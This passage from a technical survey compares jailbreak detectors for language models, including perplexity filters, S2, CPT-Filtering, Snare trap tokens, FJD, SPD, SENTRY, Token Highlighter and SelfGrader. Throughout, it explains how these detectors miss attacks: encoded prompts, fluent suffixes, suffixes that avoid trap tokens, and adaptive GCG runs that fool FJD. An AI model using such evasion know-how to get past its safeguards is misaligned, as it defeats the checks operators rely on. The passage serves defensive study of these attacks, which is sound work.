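Boreiko and colleagues also ranked all pairs by their frequency in Dolma and plotted which ranks the attacks used. The adapted attacks shifted toward common pairs throughout the distribution, resembling the Alpaca instructions. A lower threshold could catch some of these attacks, but it would flag more benign prompts as the two distributions became more similar.

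The breadth of the collection has a similar drawback. Counting pairs in code and online discussion should help the filter accept such text, which caused many false alarms for earlier filters. But the same counts make those pairs look less strange when an optimizer places them in an English sentence. Because the table pools all its sources, a pair common in code counts as common even in a request about cooking, where it is out of place.

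A pair model also doesn't measure whether a longer passage makes sense, because it scores each word using only the one before it. If "of a" occurs 4,999 times in the small example above, its probability is 0.1. The phrase "a cup of a cup" then has a perplexity of about 32, lower than the 46 of "a cup of tea", because each word commonly follows the previous one.

Meeting the limit in this study therefore requires a weaker form of fluency than AutoDAN or AdvPrompter is designed to produce. A neural language model uses the whole prompt as context, so it can assign a word a low probability even when the word pair is common. How surprising a word should be also depends on the context. A surprisal of 4 nats is ordinary where dozens of words could come next, but odd where the model gave one word nearly all the probability.

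## 2024 to 2026: surprise relative to uncertainty, characters per token, and planted tokens

Perplexity filters don't account for how certain the model was before each token. The forum post that reproduced Alon and Kamfonas's plot also proposed S2, a metric that corrects for this by subtracting the model's uncertainty from each token's surprisal. Two later defenses don't use token probabilities. CPT-Filtering (October 2025) counts how many characters each token covers. Snare (February 2026) retrains the protected model so that optimizers tend to pick rare tokens that the defender chose in advance.

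Each method has a narrower use than detecting jailbreaks in general. The forum post gives no detection rate for S2. CPT-Filtering is very accurate on encoded text but was not tested on optimized suffixes. Snare greatly reduced the success of suffix attacks, mostly because the retrained model was harder to attack and only partly because the planted tokens revealed attacks.

### Subtracting the surprise that the model expected

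*Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy* calls its metric "surprise-surprise". For the token at position $t$, with a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, it is

$$S_2 = \frac{s_t - H_t}{\ln |V|}.$$

The numerator is the actual surprisal minus the expected surprisal. The denominator is the highest entropy possible, about 10.8 nats for GPT-2. Dividing by it puts models with different vocabularies on roughly the same scale. A token exactly as surprising as expected scores 0, and a more predictable one scores below 0. S2 has no upper limit, but the post's author rarely saw it exceed 1, even in suffixes.

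Suppose a model with GPT-2's vocabulary is given "She was born in" and spreads half its probability evenly over 100 well-known places and the other half evenly over 5,000 small ones. After "The Statue of Liberty is in New", it gives "York" a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest evenly among 100 other words.

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Surprisal | Entropy | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
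| She was born in | a well-known place | 0.005 | 5.30 | 7.25 | −0.18 |
| She was born in | a small village | 0.0001 | 9.21 | 7.25 | 0.18 |
| ... is in New | York | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| ... is in New | any other word | 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.10 | 0.84 |

The village and the odd word after "New" have the same surprisal, so a filter that uses only surprisal can't tell them apart. S2 can separate them, because it is 0.18 for the village and 0.84 for the odd word. S2 also handles the first word of a prompt, which Hu and colleagues had to exclude from their detector. In the "gravel" sentence, the surprisal and entropy of "She" are both 3.00, so its S2 is 0.

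### What the post measured

The author scored GCG prompts with GPT-2 and drew box plots comparing the tokens of the requests with those of the suffixes. These are the approximate centers of the plots, with surprisal and entropy also divided by $\ln |V|$:

| | Request | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Entropy | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| S2 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

According to the post, normal text has values around 0, and adversarial tokens often fall between 0.5 and 1. The medians in the suffix column don't subtract exactly, but a difference between medians need not equal the median difference. A suffix surprisal of 0.9 corresponds to 9.7 nats, close to the 10.1 in the post's simulation of Alon and Kamfonas's plot.

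According to the post, suffix tokens are very surprising even where GPT-2's entropy is low. The plots only partly support this. Entropy was about 0.6 (6.5 nats) in both the requests and the suffixes, so GPT-2 was far from certain at a typical suffix position. Subtracting entropy can improve detection only if entropy varies between positions, because subtracting a constant would lower every score equally. The gap between the two centers widened from 0.5 for surprisal to 0.7 for S2, which is encouraging but is weak evidence about error rates.

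S2 therefore remains a proposal for a detector. The author leaves validation on other models and kinds of text to future work and reports no threshold or false positive rate. The box plots compare two parts of the same attack prompts, so they don't show how S2 behaves on benign prompts with code, web addresses or misspellings.

### The same idea in other tasks

The principle has some support outside jailbreak detection. *Adaptive Pre-training Data Detection for Large Language Models via Surprising Tokens* (2024) uses it to test whether a text was in a model's training data. It selects improbable tokens at positions where entropy is low, on the grounds that a low probability means little where the model was uncertain.

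Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz (2025), in *Oddballness*, used a related score to find grammatical errors. For a token with probability $p$, oddballness adds up how far each more probable token exceeds it:

$$\xi = \sum_j \max(0,\; p_j - p).$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. In the example above, the small village scores 0.49 and the odd word after "New" scores 0.99, while "York" and the well-known places score 0.

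On English essays by language learners, oddballness beat plain probability with all six models tested individually, but only by 1.1 to 2.5 points of F0.5, a variant of F1 that favors precision. The gain was 1.5 to 5.4 points on six datasets in five languages, all scored with Mistral 7B. Oddballness also needed less retuning across those datasets, as its best threshold stayed between 0.78 and 0.94 while the best probability threshold varied by a factor of 50. A jailbreak filter would benefit from the same stability, because its operator can't retune it for every kind of traffic.

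Grammatical errors are a different problem from GCG suffixes, which already stand out by surprisal alone. Correcting for entropy would be more useful against attacks with moderately surprising tokens, but it can miss some of them. In the earlier example of a fluent suffix, the optimizer chose among 50 equally probable tokens at each position, so surprisal equaled entropy and S2 was 0 whichever tokens it picked.

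### How a tokenizer learns common strings

*Broken-Token*, by Shaked Zychlinski and Yuval Kainan of the software company JFrog, introduced CPT-Filtering. This method requires only the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before the model runs, whereas S2 requires the model's full set of predictions at every position. CPT-Filtering targets prompts that hide a request in a cipher or another encoding, which a language model can sometimes decode even when a separate safety filter cannot.

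Most current tokenizers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes (single characters, in English). It then repeatedly finds the most common pair of adjacent tokens in a large body of text and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token.

For example, suppose the text contains "the" five times, "then" twice and "he" once. The pair "h" and "e" occurs eight times, so "he" becomes the first new token. Next, "t" and "he" occur together seven times and become "the". Finally, "the" and "n" become "then". The tokenizer can now represent "then" as one token, but the same word written backwards, "neht", takes four because it contains none of the learned strings.

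Encoded text has this problem throughout. Its strings rarely occurred in the tokenizer's training text, so the tokenizer splits them into short pieces. The filter measures this as characters per token (CPT), the prompt's length in characters divided by its length in tokens. "Then" has a CPT of 4 and "neht" a CPT of 1.

In the paper's example, GPT-4o's tokenizer splits 613 characters of a famous speech into 128 tokens, a CPT of 4.8. After a cipher replaces each letter with another, the passage still has 613 characters but takes 294 tokens, a CPT of 2.1. The filter flags any prompt whose CPT is below a threshold, 2.92 for this tokenizer.

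### Near-perfect accuracy on five encodings

Zychlinski and Kainan collected about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets. They encoded each one in five ways: as binary digits, in Base64 (a standard way to write data as printable characters), with a letter-shifting cipher, backwards, and in leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. The full test contained about 120,000 prompts.

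| Tokenizer | CPT threshold | Accuracy, reversed text | Accuracy, each other encoding | Ordinary prompts flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 1.2% |

The paper doesn't report the false positive rates in the last column, but its accuracy figures allow an estimate. For each tokenizer, accuracy is identical on four very different encodings, most likely because the filter catches nearly all of the encoded prompts and wrongly flags the same ordinary prompts each time. Each comparison contains equal numbers of ordinary and encoded prompts, so an overall error rate of 0.4% means the filter flags 0.8% of the ordinary ones.

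Those rates are far below the 6% to 9% that Jain and colleagues measured for perplexity filters on ordinary instructions, though the data differ. The researchers chose the thresholds on the same prompts they used for scoring. This probably had little effect, because they tuned only one number on 120,000 prompts. A change in traffic could matter more, since long identifiers and some kinds of code may also split into short pieces. A programmer who pastes in Base64 data for a legitimate reason would also trigger the filter, because it detects encoding regardless of intent.

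Perplexity under three small language models did not clearly separate the encoded prompts from the originals. Some encodings are probably easy to predict once they have begun, such as binary text, which consists of only two digits and spaces. Adding characters per token (CPT) made the separation clear.

The filter worked on prompts as short as about three tokens with all four tokenizers. This makes it possible to check partly encoded messages by computing CPT in a sliding window of five tokens. *Broken-Token* gives one example of this version but no error rates. As with windowed perplexity, each additional window is another chance for a false alarm, so the error rates for whole prompts don't apply.

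### Chinese, Arabic and optimized suffixes

The threshold fails on ordinary Chinese and Arabic. A Chinese character can stand for a whole word, so even an efficient tokenizer produces few characters per token (CPT), in the same range as encoded English.

Zychlinski and Kainan therefore add a check with GPT-2's tokenizer, which learned from mostly English text and often splits the bytes of one Chinese or Arabic character across several tokens. Each of these tokens, decoded separately, yields at least one meaningless character, so the decoded text is longer than the original. A three-character Chinese greeting takes six tokens, which makes the ratio of decoded to original length at least 2. For the English prompts and their encoded versions, the ratio is 1. The filter can use this difference to recognize scripts like Chinese and Arabic and apply the CPT threshold only to the remaining text.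 The researchers did not test encoded Chinese or Arabic, or ordinary text in other languages.

They also did not test GCG or any other optimized suffix. CPT depends on how a text is spelled and does not measure whether its words belong together. GCG builds suffixes from tokens in the model's vocabulary, many of which are whole words or long pieces of words, so a suffix can be gibberish and still have an ordinary CPT. A fluent attack made of common words is even harder for the filter to detect. CPT-Filtering takes little compute and is best seen as a complement to perplexity filters, for a kind of attack that they handle poorly.

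### Planting the trace in advance

With most detectors, the defender has to guess what trace an attack will leave in the text. Boreiko and colleagues found that this trace can also depend on the target model. In *Snare*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) try to control what trace the attack leaves.

One defense fine-tunes the model so that 100 trap tokens, which hardly ever occur in ordinary text, appear to help an attacker. On the retrained model, a suffix with a trap token scores better on the attacker's objective than similar suffixes without one, and the gradients point toward swaps that add trap tokens. The model also learns to answer such suffixes with a harmless reply that isn't a refusal. Some attacks treat any non-refusal as success, so they stop with a suffix that doesn't work.

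The intended result is that an attack either fails or succeeds with a suffix that contains a trap token. To find such suffixes, the defender computes the share of a prompt's tokens that are traps:

$$\Phi = \frac{\text{number of trap tokens}}{\text{number of tokens in the prompt}}.$$

Du and colleagues set the threshold at the 80th percentile of this score on ordinary instructions. That percentile is 0, so a single trap token flags a prompt. The check takes about 0.0002 seconds and doesn't require a second model.

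### How many attacks the traps caught

The main test ran five suffix attacks on three open models, with 100 harmful requests for each pair of attack and model, or 1,500 attempts in total. Without a defense, 53% succeeded. With Snare, 124 attempts (8.3%) succeeded, and 109 of those used a suffix that contained a trap token.

| Attack | Successes in 300 attempts | With a trap token |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 91 | 91 |
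| JSAA | 15 | 10 |
| GCG | 9 | 4 |
| Probe | 5 | 1 |
| AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) | 4 | 3 |

The paper's overall tracing rate of 87.9% comes mostly from Transfer, an attack that seeks suffixes effective on several models. The combined rate for the other four attacks is 18 out of 33, or 55%. Probe has the lowest rate. It uses a small language model to screen candidate tokens, and the researchers suggest this keeps the search away from the traps.

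If an operator blocks every flagged prompt, the remaining success rate is 15 in 1,500, or 1%. Retraining prevented about 680 of the roughly 800 successes against the undefended models, and tracing caught another 109. In the same test, a perplexity filter reduced the average success rate only from 53% to 36%. It stopped most GCG prompts but had no effect on AutoDAN or JSAA.

Du and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same 100 harmful requests they used for testing, which could have made the defense look better than it was. To check, they ran JSAA against LLaMA-3-8B with rephrased requests and with a separate collection. The attack's success rates were 0% and 0.2% with Snare, compared with 93% and 97% without it. At least for that attack and model, the protection did not depend on fine-tuning with the test requests.

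### False traces on ordinary text

The researchers also ran the check on three benign datasets of questions and everyday reasoning. The results differ sharply between models:

| Model | Attack success, no defense | Untraced success with Snare | Benign texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59% | 1.0% | at most 0.38% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 33% | 0.2% | at most 0.38% |
| Vicuna-13B | 68% | 1.8% | 3.28% to 6.36% |

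The difference comes from the tokenizers. For Qwen and LLaMA, a word with a space before it is a different token from the same word without one, and the version without a space can be very rare. The defender can use the rare version as a trap and match it exactly. Vicuna's tokenizer works differently, so the defender checks for rare strings of characters instead, some of which also appear in ordinary writing.

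Vicuna's false alarms may be more frequent on other text. The 90th percentile of Vicuna's scores was 0.01 on the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold, so at least about one in ten of those instructions contained a trap string and would be flagged.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the check soon misses nearly all successful attacks. At a threshold of 0.01, the share of successful attacks traced fell from 87.9% to 76.6%, and at 0.03 it fell to 4%. Most traced suffixes must therefore have contained very few trap tokens. A prompt of 40 tokens with one trap scores 0.025, which is below the 0.03 threshold. Because the score is the share of trap tokens in the whole prompt, a long request would dilute it, just as it dilutes average perplexity. Dilution has no effect at a threshold of 0.

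### When the attacker avoids the traps

Snare's traps can only mark text that an optimizer produced while searching against the retrained model. Du and colleagues report no tracing results for jailbreaks written by people or by another language model. Retraining still reduced the success rate of human-written jailbreaks from 38% to 4%, so the model gained some protection that doesn't depend on the traps.

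An adaptive test with GCG on Qwen-2.5-7B supports the same conclusion. When the attacker knew every trap token and avoided them all, almost no suffixes contained one, so the check had almost nothing to detect. However, none of the attacks succeeded, even with up to eight times as many search steps. Even in the ordinary setting, only 20% of GCG suffixes on this model contained a trap token.

Retraining therefore explains the whole result, and the test provides little evidence of how well tracing would hold up. GCG was also an easy attack to stop, because it had no successes on the retrained Qwen model even before it avoided the traps. Transfer would be a harder test, because it succeeded in 30% of attempts against the retrained models. Snare's low final success rate depends on all of those suffixes containing a trap token, and the researchers did not test whether Transfer could still succeed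 without trap tokens.

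## 2025 to 2026: signals in the first tokens of the model's reply

Most of the detectors described so far examine the prompt, so they have little to measure when an attack uses ordinary words. From 2025, several research groups looked at the start of the model's reply instead. Free Jailbreak Detection, SPD and SENTRY measure the model's confidence in its opening tokens. Token Highlighter starts from an agreeing reply and finds the prompt tokens that affect it most.

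These signals picked out many human-written jailbreaks that perplexity could not separate from benign prompts. But the results depend heavily on the model. On Vicuna, the first tokens of the reply were more predictable after some attacks than after benign prompts, the reverse of the usual pattern.

### Why ordinary words can disturb the reply

The surprisal of a prompt token depends only on the text up to that token, while the model's prediction for the first reply token depends on the entire prompt, including what it asks for. A role-play story can therefore consist of probable words and still lead a safety-trained model to split its probability between agreeing and refusing.

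The table shows invented probabilities for the first token of two replies:

| | Ordinary question | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| "I", beginning a refusal | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| "Here" | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Highest probability | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Entropy | 0.22 | 0.85 |

*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a sample of 1,000 prompts, one or two tokens usually had most of the probability after a benign prompt. After an attack, more tokens were likely and entropy was higher.

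In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) offer three hypotheses about the cause. Safety training may keep some probability on a refusal even when an attack succeeds, jailbreaks may be unlike the prompts in the training data, or the attack may draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt.

An optimized attack can also have the opposite effect. Suppose the optimizer maximizes the probability of one agreeing token, and let $z_v$ be the score that the model gives token $v$ before converting scores to probabilities. The loss is minus the log probability of the target token, and its derivative is

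$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} p_v - 1 & \text{if } v \text{ is the target,} \\ p_v & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Reducing the loss therefore raises the target's score and lowers every other score. Candogan and colleagues use this derivation to explain why attacks shift the scores, but they call it an intuition, not a proof. By itself, it predicts lower entropy in the opening of the reply, whereas they observed higher entropy. Whether entropy rises or falls presumably depends on how much probability remains on the refusal. A detector that always flags high entropy will miss attacks that leave the refusal almost no probability.

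### Free Jailbreak Detection: confidence in one token

Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD) reads the probability of the most likely first reply token, which Chen and colleagues call the model's confidence. It flags the prompt if confidence is below a threshold. Before reading it, FJD makes two changes. It puts a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant" in front of the prompt, and it divides the model's scores by a temperature $\tau$:

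$$\text{confidence} = \max_v \frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/\tau}}.$$

Changing the temperature can change which of two prompts gives the higher confidence. In an example from the paper, scores of 10, 9 and 1 give a confidence of 0.73, while scores of 10, 8 and 8 give 0.79. At a temperature of 2, the values fall to 0.62 and 0.58, so the order reverses. A higher temperature lowers confidence more when several other tokens have similar scores, which Chen and colleagues report is more typical of jailbreaks. They choose the temperature using training data, so FJD needs some labeled attacks even though it trains no classifier.

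Adding the instruction improves detection more than changing the temperature does. With AutoDAN prompts (in this section, AutoDAN always means the method of Liu and colleagues) on Vicuna-7B, unmodified confidence had an AUROC of 0.16, so attacks usually produced more confident openings than benign prompts did. Changing the temperature raised the AUROC only to 0.17, adding the instruction raised it to 0.79, and doing both gave 0.80. Chen and colleagues found that the instruction affected replies to benign prompts more than replies to jailbreaks, so it raises benign confidence more.

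The tests of FJD covered six open models, with benign prompts from three datasets. The table compares FJD's AUROC with that of average perplexity. The human-written jailbreaks use role-play, demands not to refuse and similar framing.

| Model | GCG, perplexity | GCG, FJD | AutoDAN, perplexity | AutoDAN, FJD | Human-written, perplexity | Human-written, FJD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
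| Llama 2 13B | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Guanaco-7B | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Guanaco-13B | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.84 |

The best evidence for using the reply's first tokens comes from human-written jailbreaks. On these, perplexity was no better than guessing on average, while FJD had an AUROC of at least 0.80 on every model. Perplexity's AUROC varied widely between templates, from 0.01 to 0.97 on Llama 2 7B, because some templates were much more predictable than benign prompts and others much less.

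Perplexity did better than FJD against GCG on four of the six models. At the threshold reported for Vicuna-7B, FJD caught 62% of GCG prompts and flagged 28% of benign ones, while perplexity caught 97% and flagged 4%. On Llama 2 7B, FJD caught 99% of GCG prompts and flagged 2% of benign ones. Because FJD's results varied this much between models, a provider would need to test it on a new model before relying on it.

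FJD adds almost no computation because the model has to predict its first reply token anyway. In a timing test on Llama 2, generating the replies took 394 seconds without a detector, 396 with FJD and 412 with a perplexity filter, so using FJD took only about 4% less time than using the perplexity filter.

The added instruction also changes the replies. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 9.4% to 19.6%, while its score on a harder benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, fell from 0.5 to 0.4. An operator who wanted the original replies would have to generate them separately and lose most of the saving.

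A variant replaces the written instruction with vectors trained to make the model confident on benign prompts and uncertain on jailbreaks. With Vicuna-7B, training the vectors on GCG and AutoDAN prompts raised the AUROC for detecting AutoDAN from 0.80 to 0.997. The AUROC for Cipher, an encoding attack absent from the training data, rose from 0.86 to 0.93.

FJD did not withstand an adaptive attack. When Chen and colleagues included the detector in GCG's objective, its AUROC on Vicuna-7B fell to 0.48. Suffixes optimized in the same way on other models were still detectable on Vicuna-7B, with AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.90. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping the detector secret, though keeping detectors secret offered little protection in image classification.

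### SPD: a classifier on 250 scores

Single Pass Detection (SPD) records the negative log probability of each of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions in the model's reply. It passes these 250 numbers to a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between labeled attacks and benign prompts.

Candogan and colleagues count this as one forward pass. Strictly, a model that writes one token at a time needs four more short steps to reach the fifth position, but it would take them anyway when it replies.

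If attacks on a model make the openings of its replies unusually confident, the classifier can learn that pattern, whereas a threshold that flags only low confidence would miss them. This may be why SPD did much better than FJD against GCG on Vicuna-13B, although the two tests used different data.

Candogan and colleagues tested only attacks that had already succeeded. PAP, like PAIR, uses a language model to rewrite requests, and it relies on persuasion techniques.

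| Prompts flagged | Llama 2 7B, SPD | Llama 2 7B, perplexity | Vicuna-13B, SPD | Vicuna-13B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 99.8% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 75.3% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 0% | 95.8% | 0% |
| PAIR | not tested | not tested | 79.3% | 100% |
| PAP | not tested | not tested | 84.0% | 0% |
| Benign, AlpacaEval | 0.3% | 0.3% | 12.5% | 0.3% |
| Benign, QNLI questions | 0% | 3.6% | 11.7% | 2.7% |

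The 100% figure for perplexity on PAIR is hard to explain, because PAIR writes fluent text and Chen and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.23 for perplexity against PAIR on the same model.

SPD was nearly perfect on Llama 2. On Vicuna, it caught 94% of the attacks in the test, but its overall false positive rate was 11.8%. At those rates, about three-quarters of its flags would be false in a stream where 4.2% of prompts are attacks.

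The Vicuna classifier produced more false positives on code, flagging 67.6% of prompts from a coding dataset that was not in its training data. Adding 200 examples from that dataset reduced the rate to 8.6%. The Llama 2 classifier flagged only 0.2% without any extra training.

SPD also depends on which attacks it has seen. Candogan and colleagues trained versions for Vicuna on different attacks and measured the share of each attack that they caught:

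| Training attacks | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98.0% | 0% | 5.3% | 36.0% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 98.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| GCG and AutoDAN | 97.7% | 95.8% | 13.3% | 44.0% |
| PAIR | 34.0% | 13.3% | 82.7% | 84.0% |

The classifier trained on GCG caught no AutoDAN attacks. On this model, at least, it seems to learn the pattern that one family of attacks leaves in the reply, rather than a general sign of jailbreaking. Candogan and colleagues point out that retraining takes only seconds, but an operator still has to find examples of each new family first.

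Some commercial services return only the five most likely tokens at each position. For these, SPD reads 25 positions instead of five. It caught 87% of attacks on GPT-3.5, 85% on GPT-4 (from only 40 attacks) and 91% on GPT-4o-mini, with false positive rates of 10% to 13%.

Classifying the model's internal activations instead of its output scores reduced false positives on Vicuna to 0.25% or less. The activations therefore contained information needed to separate the prompts that was partly missing from the scores SPD uses. Outside users of a closed model cannot access those activations.

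In an adaptive test on Llama 2, GCG had to keep the reply's probabilities close to their benign average, and it never found a working suffix within the search limit. The attack did not target the trained classifier directly, and the search may have failed only because the optimizer was weak, as in the earlier tests of perplexity filters. Alshaalan and Rodrigues later compared SPD with their own detector of lasting rises in prompt entropy.

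### SENTRY: weighting uncertainty by relevance

Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, use the first ten reply tokens and give more weight to those that carry meaning. Their system, SENTRY, removes each token from its sentence in turn and measures how much the meaning changes, using the similarity between averaged word vectors. If $R_i$ is the change caused by removing token $i$, the score is

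$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{R_i}{\sum_j R_j}\, s_i.$$

For example, suppose a reply had only two tokens, with surprisals of 0.1 and 2.0 and relevances of 0.2 and 0.6. The weights would be 0.25 and 0.75, giving a score of 1.53 instead of the plain average of 1.05.

$s_i$ is the surprisal of the token the model wrote, not the entropy, despite the paper's title. SENTRY always has the model choose the most probable token, so each surprisal is the negative log of the confidence FJD would measure at that position before its two adjustments. The score is therefore close to an average of FJD's signal over ten tokens.

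The test included 50 benign prompts, 50 plain harmful requests and 50 jailbreaks. The harmful requests are a useful control, because they show whether the score responds to the attack or only to the subject. The table gives the average of the middle half of the scores in each group:

| Model | Benign | Plain harmful | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
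| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

On the Llama models and Mistral, the jailbreaks stood out from both benign prompts and plain harmful requests. A plain harmful request can score very low because the model refuses it with a familiar phrase. On Vicuna, jailbreaks scored slightly lower than benign prompts, so the signal failed there, as FJD's unmodified confidence had.

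On Llama 3 8B, ten tokens separated the groups about as well as 250 did. The 50 jailbreaks for each model used one template filled with different requests. They combined role-play with changes such as inserted words or corrupted characters, so they were not purely semantic jailbreaks. The researchers did not test GCG, AutoDAN or an attacker who knew about SENTRY.

Rubenbauer and colleagues set SENTRY's threshold at the 75th percentile of benign scores. This requires no attack examples, but by design it flags about a quarter of those benign prompts. When 4.2% of prompts are attacks, about 85% of flags would be false even if SENTRY caught every attack.

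The threshold may also transfer poorly. On Llama 3 8B, it was 0.21 for the original 50 prompts, but the middle half of 2,000 benign prompts from another dataset averaged 0.24, so SENTRY would probably have flagged more than half of the 2,000. Rubenbauer and colleagues call the two samples fairly consistent. Their gap from jailbreaks is, but their false positive rate is not.

SENTRY's F1 on Llama 3 8B was 0.84, compared with 0.69 for the same surprisals without relevance weights and 0.63 for Llama Guard. Flagging every prompt would have given 0.5, since a third of the prompts were successful attacks. The comparison with Llama Guard is unfair, because it had only ten tokens of a reply to judge. The relevance weights made no difference on Llama 2 and lowered F1 on Vicuna from 0.67 to 0.45.

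### Token Highlighter: influence instead of improbability

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Token Highlighter*, ask which prompt tokens most affect the model's willingness to agree. Their method takes a fixed agreeing sentence $y$ and computes its probability as the reply to prompt $x$. It then computes the gradient of the log probability with respect to each token's embedding $e_i$, the vector that represents the token inside the model. The length of this gradient is the token's influence:

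$$I_i = \left\lVert \nabla_{e_i} \ln p(y \mid x) \right\rVert_2.$$

A large value means a small change to the embedding could greatly change the probability of agreement. The method selects the quarter of tokens with the greatest influence and shrinks their embeddings, multiplying them by 0.3 on Vicuna-7B and 0.5 on Llama 2 7B. The model then answers the altered prompt. Shrinking a token's embedding weakens the token, which does less damage to benign prompts than deleting it would.

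Influence and improbability measure different things. Unlike surprisal, influence depends on the whole prompt and on a possible reply after it. A token can have either property without the other:

| | Strong influence on agreement | Little influence on agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Improbable | A token in a GCG suffix | A rare name in a harmless question |
| Probable | Part of a request to begin by agreeing | An ordinary word in a long story |

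In the paper's GCG example, the method highlighted only tokens in the suffix. In TAP's natural-language prompts, it highlighted role-play and instructions to begin the reply by agreeing. A perplexity filter would be unlikely to select those words.

Token Highlighter also highlighted tokens in benign prompts, including words such as "How" and "Please" and some punctuation, so high influence is not evidence of an attack. The method alters the most influential quarter of the tokens in every prompt and does not classify prompts as attacks or benign. It ranks tokens by the length of the gradient, which has no sign, so a token that makes agreement less likely can rank as highly as one that makes it more likely.

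Across six attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN and a human-written template, the average success rate on Vicuna-7B fell from 73% to 14%. The best competing defense that kept replies useful lowered it to 24%. Llama 2 already resisted most attacks, and every defense brought the success rate on it close to zero.

Shrinking the embeddings more gives more protection but worse replies. Hu, Chen and Ho also combined the method with a system prompt that reminds the model to behave responsibly. Shrinking embeddings to half their length reduced attack success from 43% to 36%, and the win rate on AlpacaEval from 68% to 65%. Shrinking them to 0.3 of their length reduced attack success to 2% and the win rate to 54%.

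Attacks optimized against the defense raised the attack success rate by at most 10 percentage points on Vicuna and 2 on Llama 2. This is a better result against adaptive attacks than FJD's, but it measures attack success rather than detection.

### Asking the model for a grade

*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instructs a model to grade the prompt's harmfulness from 0 to 100, then averages the possible grades, weighting each by the probability of its number token. A second query grades how benign the prompt is, and the final score combines the two. The token probabilities reflect the model's assessment of harm rather than a statistical trace left by the attack.

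On Llama-3-8B, SelfGrader let through 1% of GCG prompts, 1% of AutoDAN prompts and 6% of human-written jailbreaks, with a false positive rate of 1.9%. It let through 52% of harmful requests in a multilingual test. Removing the worked examples from the grading instructions raised the average share of attacks that passed from 13% to 70%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Token Highlighter, which reduced average attack success from 10% to 3% but needed 15.2 seconds per prompt and about 65 GB of extra GPU memory. SelfGrader needed 0.78 seconds and 0.4 GB. Hu, Chen and Ho had described Token Highlighter, their method, as needing little computation because it adds only one query, but computing gradients requires storing intermediate results for the whole prompt. Token Highlighter ran out of memory on two of the nine attacks.

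### Cost, access and coverage

The methods report different measures, so this table supports only rough comparisons.

| Method | Access needed | Added work | GCG | AutoDAN | Jailbreaks in ordinary language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FJD | Scores for the first reply token | A short instruction | AUROC 0.71–1.00 | AUROC 0.75–0.96 | AUROC 0.80–0.97, human-written |
| SPD | Top scores at several reply positions | A small trained classifier | 99–100% caught | 96–100% caught | 79% of PAIR and 84% of PAP caught |
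| SENTRY | Probabilities of ten reply tokens | Word-vector comparisons | Not tested | Not tested | F1 0.45–0.84, mixed templates |
| Token Highlighter | Weights and gradients | A forward and a backward pass | Success cut from 13% to 8% | Success cut from 2% to 0% | Success cut from 8% to 4%, human-written |
| SelfGrader | Scores for number tokens | Two grading queries | 99% caught | 99% caught | 94% caught, human-written |

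The Token Highlighter figures come from Zhang and colleagues' test on Llama-3-8B, where most attacks failed even without a defense. There was therefore less room for improvement than on Vicuna, where attack success started at 73%.

FJD and perplexity fail on different attacks, so a provider could use both. Perplexity would catch most plain GCG suffixes on Vicuna, and FJD would catch many of the human-written jailbreaks. Running both would take little computation, but it would produce more false positives than either method alone.

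Because FJD, SPD and SENTRY read the reply, their scores can suggest that a prompt is an attack but don't identify which prompt tokens are responsible. Token Highlighter does rank the prompt tokens, but it also ranks them in benign prompts, so an operator would need another detector to decide when the ranking matters.

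## May 2026: detecting a lasting rise in token entropy

FJD, SPD and SENTRY need the start of the model's reply. In May 2026, Alshaalan and Rodrigues returned to analyzing the prompt with CPD Online. CPD stands for change-point detection, which means finding when a stream of measurements starts to behave differently. The detector adds up how far the model's entropy exceeds its usual level, token by token, and raises an alarm when the total is large enough. It can therefore flag a suffix even if no single token in it looks improbable.

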